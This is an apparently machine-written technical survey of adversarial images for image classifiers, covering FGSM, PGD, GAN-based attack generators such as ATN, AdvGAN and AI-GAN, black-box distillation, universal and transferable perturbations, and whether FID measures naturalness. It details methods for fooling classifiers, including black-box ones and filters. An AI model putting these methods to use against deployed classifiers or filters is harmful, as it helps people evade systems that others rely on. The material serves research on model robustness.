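# Adversarial images made by generative models, and the Fréchet Inception Distance as a test of their naturalness

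## Adversarial examples, generative networks and four senses of "natural"

An adversarial image is one designed so that an image classifier mislabels it but people still recognize what it shows. Early methods added faint noise to a photograph. From about 2018, researchers also used generative models, which are neural networks that produce images, starting with generative adversarial networks (GANs) and later using diffusion models. They usually claim that these images still look natural, and many support the claim with a single number, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues, 2017) introduced FID for a different purpose, to measure how well a GAN imitates the images it learned from. How useful FID is for judging an adversarial image depends on what "natural" means, and the word covers at least four separate properties.

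### Classifiers and attackers

A classifier is a function $f$ that takes an image $x$ and returns one label from a fixed list. The image is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, often on a scale from 0 (dark) to 1 (bright). A neural network computes its answer through many layers of arithmetic, using adjustable constants called parameters, $\theta$. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is small when the network assigns high confidence to the true label $y$. Most of the experiments use a few public collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (tiny colour photographs in ten classes), CelebA (faces of celebrities) and ImageNet (photographs, usually in 1,000 classes).

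*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) adopts a broad definition of an adversarial example: any input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker modifies an existing sample and the result stays similar to it. Images that a generative model creates from scratch fit the first definition but not the second.

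In a targeted attack, the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, $f(x') = t$, such as "dog" for an image of a cat. In an untargeted attack, any wrong answer counts as a success, $f(x') \neq y$. The attack success rate is the share of attacked images on which the attacker gets the desired result.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the target classifier, the model they want to fool. NIST calls an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may still be able to submit images and see how it classifies them. Gray-box attacks lie in between. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks*, say that most black-box attacks of the time relied on transfer. The attacker builds an image that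 fools a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hopes that it fools the target classifier too. Adversarial images often do transfer in this way. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, made adversarial digits against one network and found that a second network, which they had trained to resist such images, still misread 19.6% of them.

The standard way to keep an attack faint is to cap the size of the change, as measured by a norm. A change whose norm is at most a fixed limit $\varepsilon$ is called a bounded perturbation. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single number in the image. The $L_2$ norm is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The two norms can rank changes very differently. Shifting all 784 pixels of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an $L_\infty$ norm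 of 0.1 and an $L_2$ norm of 2.8. Turning a single pixel from black to white gives 1 for both norms, so this change is ten times as large as the first by the $L_\infty$ norm but only about a third as large by the $L_2$ norm.

### Two gradient attacks

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced, takes a single step. The gradient of the loss with respect to the image shows, for every pixel, whether brightening or darkening it makes the loss rise. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every pixel by the full allowance:

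$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)).$$

They argue that such small nudges suffice because networks behave almost linearly. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, with weights of average size $m$. Moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the score by $\varepsilon m n$. This change grows with the number of pixels, while the $L_\infty$ norm stays at $\varepsilon$, so many invisible changes add up to a large change in the output. In their best-known demonstration, $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step of an 8-bit image, and the network classified a panda as a gibbon. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also gives the targeted version, which lowers the loss for the wanted label $t$ instead of raising the loss for the true one: $x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x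 L(\theta, x, t))$.

FGSM's virtue is speed, as Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out, and it makes no attempt to find the smallest perturbation that works. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step with a shorter stride $\alpha$ and, after each step, pulls the image back inside the limit:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi\left(x^{k} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{k}, y))\right).$$

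For an $L_\infty$ limit, the projection $\Pi$ clips every pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treat FGSM as one-step PGD and start PGD from random points inside the limit. They ran PGD from 100,000 starting points for each of five test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will do much better. They also used PGD in a defence called adversarial training, which trains the network on images that PGD has just attacked.

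### How generative models make images

A GAN consists of two neural networks that train against each other. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, who proposed the design, liken one to a team of counterfeiters and the other to the police. The generator $G$ takes a latent code $z$, a vector of random numbers, and turns it into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ receives either a training image or a generated one and returns the probability that it came from the training data. Both networks work on the same quantity, one to lower it and the other to raise it:

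$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The discriminator raises it by scoring real images near 1 and generated ones near 0. The generator can affect only the second term, which it lowers by producing images that score high. Training alternates between one or more steps for $D$ and one step for $G$. The "adversarial" in the name refers to this contest, not to fooling an outside classifier.

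If the networks had unlimited capacity and the discriminator were always optimal, training would end with generated images distributed exactly like the training data, and $D$ would output ½ for every image. Real training falls short of this, sometimes because of mode collapse, in which the generator maps many codes to a few kinds of image. Each image may be convincing, but together they lack the variety of the training data.

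An attacker can exploit the generator's map from codes to images. Researchers often assume that natural images fill only a thin region of pixel space, the data manifold, and that a good generator's output stays close to it. If so, a small change in $z$ alters something like the shape of a digit, whereas a small change to the pixels would add speckle. Song, Shu and colleagues (2018) use this in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* by searching for codes whose images the target classifier labels incorrectly.

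A diffusion model works by removing noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, start from a training image $x_0$ and mix in Gaussian noise over 1,000 steps. After step $t$ the result is

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\,n,$$

where $n$ is pure noise and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0; by the last step the photograph's weight is under one per cent. A network learns to estimate $n$ from $x_t$ and $t$. To make a new image, the model begins with pure noise and runs the steps backwards. At each one the network estimates the noise, the sampler subtracts a fraction of that estimate, rescales, and (except at the very end) adds a little fresh noise. A GAN produces its image in one pass, whereas this procedure passes through a thousand intermediate images, and an attacker can interfere at any of them.

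### Bounded and unrestricted adversarial images

Song and colleagues define both kinds of adversarial image formally. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of all digital images, and let $\mathcal{O}$ be the part of it that contains the legitimate ones, meaning those that look realistic to people. An oracle $o$, which stands for human judgement, gives every image in $\mathcal{O}$ its true label. The classifier $f$ is less choosy and returns a label for anything in $\mathcal{I}$, including static. Let $\mathcal{T} \subset \mathcal{O}$ be a set of test images. The adversarial images that come from bounded perturbations are then

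$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid \exists x' \in \mathcal{T}:\ \|x - x'\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{and}\ f(x') = o(x') = o(x) \neq f(x)\},$$

and the unrestricted ones are

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} \mid o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

An image belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$ if it is legitimate and people and the classifier label it differently. Images in $\mathcal{A}_p$ meet both conditions and must also lie within $\varepsilon$ of some test image that has the same true label and that the classifier gets right, so $\mathcal{A}_p \subset \mathcal{A}_u$. For example, a newly made image of a stop sign in a different font and size, which drivers recognise and the classifier does not, belongs to $\mathcal{A}_u$ but not to $\mathcal{A}_p$ if it is not close to any test photograph. The definition of $\mathcal{A}_u$ also covers ordinary mistakes, such as an unaltered test photograph that the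 classifier gets wrong.

The wider definition requires someone to consult the oracle. When $\varepsilon$ is small, researchers assume that $x$ keeps the label of $x'$. An image generated from scratch has no $x'$ to take a label from, so Song and colleagues paid crowd workers to label their images, with an "N/A" button for pictures that were not legitimate or belonged to no class.

Some later authors use "unrestricted" more narrowly. In *SCOOTER*, Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) require an original image that the classifier labels correctly and a transformation not limited by any pixel-space norm. People must give both versions the same label, and their average ratings of how modified each one looks may differ by no more than a set tolerance. This definition excludes images generated from scratch. It also adds a requirement that Song and colleagues don't have, that people should not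 notice the change.

### Four properties under one word

Gilmer and colleagues had already sorted attackers by what they need to preserve. Some need a change that nobody can detect, others only need to preserve the content, and others only need an input that arouses no suspicion. These correspond roughly to three meanings of "natural": closeness to the original, label validity (people still assign the image to its intended class) and realism (a single image looks to people like a real photograph). A fourth meaning, distributional match, is that the images, taken together, have the same statistics as a set of real ones. It has no counterpart in their scheme because it is a property of a set of images rather than of a single image.

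Closeness is the easiest to measure, but it does not guarantee label validity. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned an MNIST "3" into a "5" by changing 20 pixels. When they altered digits by hand within an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.4, people gave the altered digits a different label in 88% of cases. In an ImageNet image, they replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple, a change with an $L_2$ norm of 19, and showed the result beside the original goldfinch with random noise of the same norm. A distance that avoids this problem is hard to find. If some distance always put images of the same class nearer to each other than to images of another class, giving each new image the label of its nearest neighbour would make a perfect classifier. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding such a distance is therefore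 as hard as classification itself.

An image can also have label validity without being close to the original. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture, or films a television screen, to get past a copyright filter. Viewers can still see the fight even though the pixels are very different from the original's.

An image can keep its label and still look unnatural. Song and colleagues ran PGD with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ against an MNIST classifier that had a mathematical guarantee against smaller perturbations. According to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, people can easily read MNIST digits after changes of that size. Yet annotators who saw an attacked digit paired with an untouched one picked out the attacked one 87.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An image can also look realistic but have the wrong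 label, as when an untouched photograph of a cat is presented as an adversarial dog. Similarly, Song and colleagues' generator drew some digits that annotators read as a different class from the intended one, and these were counted as failures.

Realism and distributional match can each occur without the other. Heusel and colleagues replaced 25%, 50% and then 75% of a set of CelebA faces with ImageNet pictures. The replacements were also real images, but FID rose at each step because the set looked less like CelebA. A collapsed GAN that produced one convincing face 50,000 times would also fail to match the dataset. Fazlija and colleagues observe that many ImageNet photographs are old, with low resolution, uneven lighting and artefacts. Adversarial images that reproduce these quirks may look odd to a modern viewer even though they match their source.

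Of the four properties, FID addresses only distributional match, which does not depend on labels. It compares only the means and covariances of the features that one classifier, Inception-v3, computes for two sets of images. The calculation uses no labels, does not pair images with their originals, and includes no human opinion of any single picture. Suppose the labels of the reference set, the real images that serve as the standard for an FID, were shuffled so that cats were labelled as dogs and dogs as lorries. The pictures would be the same, so the FID would be exactly zero, but label validity would be lost. A classifier that correctly identified a cat would even count as fooled.

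## Training a network to output small perturbations

FGSM and PGD work on one image at a time and need a gradient from the classifier at every step. An attacker who wants many adversarial images can instead train a second neural network to produce them. This attack generator takes an image and returns either a perturbation or the altered image in a single forward pass. Nearly all the computation happens during training, and afterwards the attacker can run the generator without access to the classifier.

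### Adversarial Transformation Networks

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained generators of this kind (ATNs) against classifiers for MNIST and ImageNet. An ATN $g$ turns an image $x$ into an altered image $g(x)$. From here on, let $f(x)$ be the classifier's whole list of class probabilities rather than just its top label. For a chosen target class $t$, training adjusts the parameters of $g$ to make the following as small as possible, summed over the training images:

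$$\beta\,L_2\big(g(x),\,x\big) + L_2\big(f(g(x)),\,r(f(x),t)\big).$$

The first term of the loss keeps the altered image close to the original. The second pushes the classifier's output towards a modified copy of its original output, produced by the function $r$. In the experiments, $r$ set the target class's entry to 1.5 times the highest probability, left the other entries unchanged and rescaled the list to sum to 1. For example, suppose a classifier gives an image of a 3 the probabilities 0.80 for "3", 0.15 for "8" and 0.05 for "7", and the target is "7". The entry for "7" becomes 1.20, and after rescaling the probabilities are 0.56 for "7", 0.37 for "3" and 0.07 for "8". The ATN therefore learns to alter the image so that the classifier ranks "7" first and "3" second, which should take a smaller change than making the classifier certain of "7". The training images need no labels because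 the loss uses the classifier's outputs instead.

The weight $\beta$ sets how important low distortion is relative to success. With one of Baluja and Fischer's designs, lowering $\beta$ from 0.010 to 0.001 raised the success rate on MNIST from 69.1% to 95.9% but made the digits less faithful to the originals. Because $\beta$ penalizes distortion without capping it, the perturbations are not strictly bounded.

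One of their side experiments shows that an attack can succeed even when the image's original label is no longer valid. They trained ten ATNs, one for each digit, and ran 1,000 images through all ten in turn. For 741 of the images, every ATN made the classifier output its target digit. By the ninth transformation, though, most of the images had faded so badly that they were usually unrecognisable.

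### AdvGAN's losses

Xiao and colleagues added a discriminator to this arrangement and called the result AdvGAN. The generator $G$ takes an image $x$ as input, instead of the random latent code used in an ordinary GAN, and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$. The discriminator $D$ is trained to distinguish the perturbed image $x + G(x)$ from real images of the same class. The target classifier $f$ also receives the perturbed image, and its parameters stay fixed.

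The generator's training combines three losses. The fooling loss is the ordinary classification loss $\ell_f$, computed as if the target class $t$ were the right answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\ell_f(x + G(x),\,t).$$

The GAN loss has the same form as in an ordinary GAN:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_x[\log(1 - D(x + G(x)))].$$

The hinge loss limits the size of the perturbation:

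$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max(0,\ \|G(x)\|_2 - c).$$

It is zero for any perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of at most $c$ and grows in proportion to the excess beyond that. The full objective is a weighted sum, which the generator lowers and the discriminator raises:

$$\min_G \max_D\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adv}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{GAN}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{hinge}}.$$

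The hinge is a soft limit, since the generator can exceed $c$ if doing so lowers the other loss terms enough. When Xiao and colleagues compared AdvGAN with other attacks, they also kept every change within an $L_\infty$ limit of 0.3 on MNIST and 8 (out of 255) on CIFAR-10. They replaced the fooling loss with Carlini and Wagner's, which measures how far the target class's score is below the highest other score and is zero once the target's score is the highest. They also replaced the GAN loss with a least-squares version that trains more stably.

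### One training step with numbers

Take a single image of a "3", with "8" as the target class, and let $c = 2$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 2$. The numbers are invented, and the logarithms are natural.

The generator outputs a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of 2.3. The classifier gives the perturbed image a probability of 0.10 of being an "8". The discriminator gives the real image 0.7 and the perturbed one 0.4. The losses are then:

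- fooling: $-\log 0.10 = 2.30$
- GAN: $\log 0.7 + \log(1 - 0.4) = -0.87$
- hinge: $2.3 - 2 = 0.3$, which counts double.

The total is $2.30 - 0.87 + 0.60 = 2.03$.

Training first updates the discriminator, changing its parameters slightly to raise the GAN loss. The discriminator now gives the real image 0.8 and the perturbed one 0.3, which raises the GAN loss to $\log 0.8 + \log 0.7 = -0.58$ and the total loss to 2.32.

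The next step updates the generator. The gradient of the total loss is backpropagated through the classifier and the discriminator, both held fixed during this step, to the perturbation and then to the generator's parameters. After the update, the same image gets a slightly different perturbation. Suppose the classifier now gives "8" a probability of 0.25, the discriminator's score for the perturbed image is 0.35, and the perturbation's norm is 2.1. Their contributions to the loss are 1.39, −0.65 and 0.20 respectively, so the total drops to 0.94.

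A larger perturbation might have raised the probability of "8" to 0.5. If that took a norm of 2.6 and left the discriminator's score unchanged, the total would be $0.69 - 0.65 + 1.20 = 1.24$. This is higher than the smaller perturbation's 0.94, so training with these weights favours the smaller one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the larger perturbation would have the lower total, 0.34 against 0.79.

FGSM uses the gradient to alter a single image, whereas AdvGAN uses it to train a network that then perturbs every later image. Each training step averages the gradient over a batch of images (128 in Xiao and colleagues' experiments).

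### Distilling a black-box classifier

An attacker who can only submit images to a classifier $b$ and see its answers has no gradient to train with. Xiao and colleagues' solution is distillation, which means training one network to imitate the outputs of another. In the static version, the attacker collects images that $b$ did not train on, records $b$'s outputs for them, and fits a surrogate $f$ to minimise

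$$\mathbb{E}_x\,H(f(x),\,b(x)),$$

where $H$ is the cross-entropy, a measure of how far apart two lists of probabilities are. AdvGAN then trains against the surrogate as if it were the target.

The weakness of this plan is that the surrogate has learned to imitate $b$ only on ordinary images. The generator looks for images that the surrogate gets wrong, and $b$ may well get those right. Dynamic distillation therefore alternates between two updates. First the generator and discriminator train for a while against the current surrogate. Then the attacker submits the newly perturbed images to $b$, and the surrogate trains on those answers as well as the answers for the originals:

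$$\mathbb{E}_x\,H(f(x),\,b(x)) + \mathbb{E}_x\,H\big(f(x + G(x)),\,b(x + G(x))\big).$$

If the generator exploits a flaw that only the surrogate has, this second update tends to remove the flaw, and the generator has to learn to exploit another.

The table gives the attack success rates that Xiao and colleagues reported for three MNIST classifiers and two CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| How the generator trained | MNIST, model A | MNIST, model B | MNIST, model C | CIFAR-10, ResNet | CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet |
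|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directly against the target classifier | 97.9% | 97.1% | 98.3% | 94.7% | 99.3% |
| Dynamic distillation | 93.4% | 90.1% | 94.0% | 78.5% | 81.8% |
| Static distillation | 30.7% | 66.6% | 87.3% | 10.3% | 13.3% |

Static distillation worked well only against model C, probably because the surrogate had the same architecture. Xiao and colleagues say that their black-box attack does not depend on transferability. That seems a bit strong to me for any method that attacks a surrogate, but their surrogate is trained on the target's outputs for the attack's own images. This requires new queries in every round.

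### Speed, defences and the MNIST challenge

AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial images in under 0.01 seconds. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and an optimisation attack in the style of Carlini and Wagner took more than three hours. AdvGAN's time excludes training its generator.

Defended classifiers were much harder to fool. Xiao and colleagues took images made to fool ordinary classifiers and tested them on versions of the same classifiers trained with one of three kinds of adversarial training. AdvGAN's success rate fell to between 5.6% and 18.7% on MNIST and between 13.9% and 29.5% on CIFAR-10. It beat FGSM in 14 of the 15 comparisons and the optimisation attack in all 15. But the attacker in this test doesn't know about the defence, so the figures measure how well the images carry over to a defended classifier. A generator trained against the defended classifier might do better.

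The paper's abstract says that AdvGAN came first in a public MNIST challenge "with 92.76% accuracy". This is the accuracy of the classifier under attack, not the attack's success rate, which was about 7%. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *mnist challenge*, released the code for an adversarially trained digit classifier, kept its weights secret and invited people to attack it with changes of at most 0.3 per pixel. They ranked the attacks by the classifier's remaining accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack. The runner-up, a PGD attack on three similar networks, left the classifier with 93.54% accuracy. The AdvGAN paper also reports a white-box attack on a public version of the classifier, which left it with 88.93% accuracy, so the attack succeeded on about 11% of images.

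In that white-box test, PGD left an accuracy of 93.66%, nearly five points higher than AdvGAN did. Some of this gap may be due to how thorough the PGD attack was. On the secret classifier, whose weights Madry and colleagues later released, 100 steps of PGD left an accuracy of 92.52%, and 50 random restarts lowered this to 89.62%. The best entry on the white-box list, from August 2021, lowered accuracy to 88.00%.

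### Universal perturbations and a hard limit

Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained attack generators without a discriminator. They also replaced the soft penalty on size with a hard limit. Whatever the generator outputs, call it $u$, they multiply by

$$\min\left(1,\ \frac{\varepsilon}{\|u\|_p}\right)$$

before adding it to the image. If the limit is 10 and the largest change in $u$ is 25, every entry shrinks to 40% of its value. The perturbation can never exceed the limit, so the loss needs no term for size and training can concentrate on fooling the classifier.

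One version of the generator takes in an image and perturbs it. Another turns a fixed pattern of random noise into a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the classifier when added to almost any image. For an untargeted attack, the generator is trained to minimise $-\log H$, where $H$ is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and the true label. The slope of this loss with respect to $H$ is $-1/H$, so images that the classifier already gets badly wrong have little further influence, and training concentrates on the images that don't yet fool it.

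They tested on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet and counted how often the perturbation changed the classifier's answer. With an $L_\infty$ limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale, universal perturbations changed the answer for 83.7% of images on the classifier VGG-16, 80.1% on VGG-19 and 82.7% on Inception. An earlier method, which builds up the pattern image by image, had reached about 78% on each. Some of the patterns looked like objects, and one made under an $L_2$ limit had a bird-like shape in its top left corner. Targeted universal perturbations, which push every image towards the same chosen class, succeeded 52.0% of the time on average over ten classes.

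The generator that perturbs each image separately changed the answer for 98.3% of images on Inception-v3 and 84.1% on VGG-19 at the same limit. On VGG-16 it changed the answer for only 80.8%, fewer than the single universal pattern did. A flexible enough generator could output that universal pattern for every image, so the lower figure suggests that training did not find the best available generator. The main advantage was again speed, at 0.28 milliseconds per image.

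### What the discriminator adds

Poursaeed and colleagues had tried adding a discriminator's loss to their universal attack, and report that it "led to sub-optimal results". Xiao and colleagues found that a discriminator helped on MNIST. Their attack succeeded on 86.2% of images with a fooling loss and a plain penalty on the $L_2$ norm, a combination much like Baluja and Fischer's loss. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised the success rate to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator raised it to 98.3%.

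The gain from the hinge makes sense, because a plain penalty discourages even small perturbations and the hinge doesn't. The gain from the discriminator is more surprising, because the GAN loss and the fooling loss conflict. If the perturbed 3s had exactly the same distribution as real 3s, the classifier would get both wrong equally often, which for these classifiers is about 1% of the time. An attack that succeeds 98% of the time must therefore produce images with a different distribution, and the target classifier itself could tell the two sets apart. So the discriminator can't be pushing the generator towards a perfect match. It may have made training steadier, or the weights may have suited the full loss better, but the ablation doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also measured only the attack's success rate, whereas the discriminator was meant to make the images look realistic.

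Xiao and colleagues tested realism with a user study on larger images. They made 100 targeted adversarial images against Inception-v3, all of which succeeded, and showed each one next to its original for two seconds. Fifty crowd workers made 500 choices about which looked more realistic. They picked the adversarial image 49.4% of the time, and guessing would give about 50%.

The $L_\infty$ limit in this study was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file and a thirtieth of the limit in the MNIST experiments. People would probably have struggled to see a change that small whatever method had produced it. The study gives good evidence that the changes were hard to see, but it included no images from PGD or from a generator trained without a discriminator, so it gives almost no evidence that the discriminator was the reason. The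 MNIST images would have been a harder test, because Song and colleagues' annotators could usually pick out the digits that PGD had altered at a limit of 0.2.

*Discriminator-Free Generative Adversarial Attack* (2021) argues that a discriminator may be unnecessary if the perturbations are small enough. Training against a discriminator makes images hard for the discriminator to tell apart, but not necessarily for people, and is less likely to converge. *Using a GAN to Generate Adversarial Examples to Facial Image Recognition* (2021) tested this by retraining an attack on face recognition without its discriminator. The success rate was 0.98, against 0.96 for a comparable model with a discriminator, and each pass through the training data took 15 minutes instead of 20. But the results without a discriminator quickly got worse as the permitted change to each pixel grew.

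A more recent experiment supports keeping the discriminator. *Disruptive Attacks on Face Swapping via Low-Frequency Perceptual Perturbations* (2025) describes perturbations that stop software from swapping one person's face for another's. The images looked much better when training included a discriminator. The final perturbation size was 0.05, nominally five times the limit in the AdvGAN user study. These results are consistent if a discriminator improves appearance only once the changes are large enough to see. This conclusion is tentative because the experiments attack different systems and the face-swapping result rests on a visual comparison of examples.

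### One generator for every target class

A targeted ATN or AdvGAN generator is trained for a single target class, so covering every class takes ten generators for the ten digits and would take 1,000 for ImageNet. *AI-GAN* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes the target class $t$ an input, so its generator computes $G(x, t)$. During training, $t$ is chosen at random for each image, and one network learns to target every class.

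They also train the discriminator to recover the true labels of adversarial images, besides separating real images from perturbed ones. Some of those adversarial images come from the generator and others from a conventional attack that runs alongside the training, which *Towards Efficiently Evaluating the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in IoT Systems* (2021), a longer version of the work, identifies as PGD. The generator has to make both the target classifier and the discriminator output the label $t$. Since the discriminator keeps getting better at labeling adversarial images correctly, the generator can't rely for long on perturbations that only fool a weak classifier.

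Against undefended classifiers, AI-GAN's average success rate was 99.14% and 98.50% on two MNIST models, and 95.39% and 95.84% on a ResNet and a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, a single generator averaged 87.76%. Bai and colleagues' table swaps AdvGAN's two CIFAR-10 results. Using the figures from the AdvGAN paper, AI-GAN's success rate is 0.7 points higher than AdvGAN's on the ResNet and 3.5 points lower on the Wide ResNet. AI-GAN is slightly ahead on both MNIST models, so its main advantage is using one generator instead of many.

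Adversarial training also weakened this attack. AI-GAN succeeded 10.7% to 23.9% of the time on defended MNIST models and 9.6% to 12.5% of the time on defended CIFAR-10 models. The CIFAR-10 rates may be little better than chance. If the test targets were drawn at random from all ten classes, as in training, an image with no perturbation would match its target about 10% of the time.

### Generators and per-image optimisation today

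Researchers have always justified attack generators partly by their speed. *NAT* (2025), a generator-based attack, still cites the computational demands of iterative methods as a reason to look for an alternative. But the attack that took three hours in Xiao and colleagues' comparison was unusually slow. Bai and colleagues list PGD at 0.7 seconds beside the AdvGAN times, apparently for the same 1,000 images. At that rate, PGD could attack about five million images during one hour of generator training. A generator is worth training when an attacker has a very large number of images, must respond in milliseconds, or will lose access to the classifier after training.

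ATNs might also be used for adversarial training, which needs a constant supply of attacked images. But the classifier changes as it learns, so a generator trained against an earlier version becomes less effective. Baluja and Fischer proposed training several ATNs against a snapshot of the classifier, mixing their images into its training data, and replacing any ATN that stopped working. They thought this was practical because an ATN for ImageNet took hours to train, while the classifier took weeks.

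Generators have little room to improve on the success rate of per-image attacks when the attacker has access to the classifier. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark in which a single FGSM step, limited to changing each pixel value by at most 16/255, fooled the ResNet-50 used to compute it on 49.2% of images. Ten smaller steps fooled it on 99.6%.

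A generator has to do in one pass what those ten steps do with a new gradient each time. *GENADA* (2026), which attacks classifiers of time series rather than images, includes a theorem about the resulting gap in quality. Under its assumptions, the gap depends on how closely the generator can approximate the best perturbation for each input and on how far training stopped short of the best generator. To reduce the gap, GENADA applies the generator repeatedly, so that each pass perturbs the output of the one before. The attack then works in steps, somewhat as PGD does, but needs no gradient while it runs.

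The case for generators is stronger when the attacker has no access to the target classifier and has to rely on transfer from a surrogate model. Wang and colleagues averaged success rates over thirteen models, five of them with defences. The best generator averaged 75.1%, while the ten-step attack that had nearly always fooled its ResNet-50 surrogate averaged 27.7%. Among attacks that perturb each image separately, the highest average was 86.4%, for a method that first retrains the surrogate.

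## Perturbation generators against classifiers they were not trained on

An attack generator can learn to exploit quirks of the one classifier it trained against. Nakka and Salzmann (2021), in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Perturbations*, tested Poursaeed and colleagues' attack with a generator trained against VGG-16 and an $L_\infty$ limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale. The attack changed VGG-16's prediction for 99.9% of images, but for only 55.5% on average across four other classifiers.

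They attribute this overfitting to the loss. A loss that depends only on the surrogate's class scores improves with any change that pushes an image across one of the surrogate's class boundaries, but another classifier's boundaries may be elsewhere. They found more similarity inside convolutional networks, which pass an image through successive layers of filters. The first layers respond to edges and colours, the middle layers to textures and the last layers to whole objects. Different networks have similar texture filters. Disturbing the first layers takes larger perturbations, and the last layers are too specific to one network.

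### Scoring the perturbed image against the original

Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, kept the class scores but changed how the loss uses them. Let $a_k$ be the surrogate's score for class $k$ on the original image, before it converts scores to probabilities, and let $a'_k$ be the score on the perturbed image. An untargeted attack usually raises the cross-entropy for the true class $y$:

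$$\mathrm{CE} = -\log\frac{e^{a'_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k}}.$$

The relativistic version replaces each score with its change from the original image:

$$\mathrm{RCE} = -\log\frac{e^{a'_y - a_y}}{\sum_k e^{a'_k - a_k}}.$$

In both cases, the slope of the loss with respect to $a'_y$ is the fraction inside the logarithm minus 1. Suppose the surrogate assigns 99% probability to the true class and the generator has just started to train, so the surrogate gives the perturbed image about the same scores as the original. The slope of the ordinary loss is then about −0.01, which gives the generator very little to learn from. In the relativistic loss, all the differences are near zero, so with 1,000 classes the fraction is about 0.001 and the slope is about −0.999.

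For a generator trained on paintings against the classifier ResNet-152, the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate (the share of images whose label changes) by 7 to 9 percentage points on four other classifiers. On DenseNet-121, it rose from 66.5% to 75.2%. Naseer and colleagues think the loss teaches the generator a contrast that doesn't depend on the kind of image, but the stronger gradients alone might explain the gain.

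The training images can come from a different domain because the surrogate's prediction can serve as $y$. Naseer and colleagues used paintings, comics and chest X-rays. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate and a perturbation limit of 16, the generator trained on paintings fooled three other ordinary classifiers on at least 98.9% of ImageNet photographs. The best per-image attack in their comparison, using the same surrogate, fooled them on 59.2% to 75.2%.

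It is unclear whether training on paintings helped the generator fool other classifiers. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, a generator trained on comics fooled ResNet-152 more often than one trained on ImageNet (58.2% against 52.6%), but one trained on paintings did worse than either (47.9%). With ResNet-152 as the surrogate and VGG-16 as the target, the ImageNet generator did best. The main benefit of training on other domains is that the attacker doesn't need the target classifier's training images.

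The attack was much weaker when the surrogate also came from another domain. With a network that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays as the surrogate, generators trained on paintings or comics fooled ImageNet classifiers 29% to 48% of the time at a perturbation limit of 10, compared with 17% to 24% for Gaussian noise. The success rate of about 88% in the paper's conclusion matches its result for VGG-19 at a limit of 32, where noise alone changed VGG-19's classification of 61% of images.

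### Pushing features apart

Nakka and Salzmann dropped the class scores altogether. Let $f_\ell(x)$ be the array of numbers that the surrogate computes at a middle layer $\ell$. Their generator learns to raise the feature-separation loss,

$$\|f_\ell(x) - f_\ell(x')\|_F^2,$$

which is the sum of the squared differences between the two arrays. The loss has no labels and no class boundary, so the generator has to disturb textures that other networks are also likely to use.

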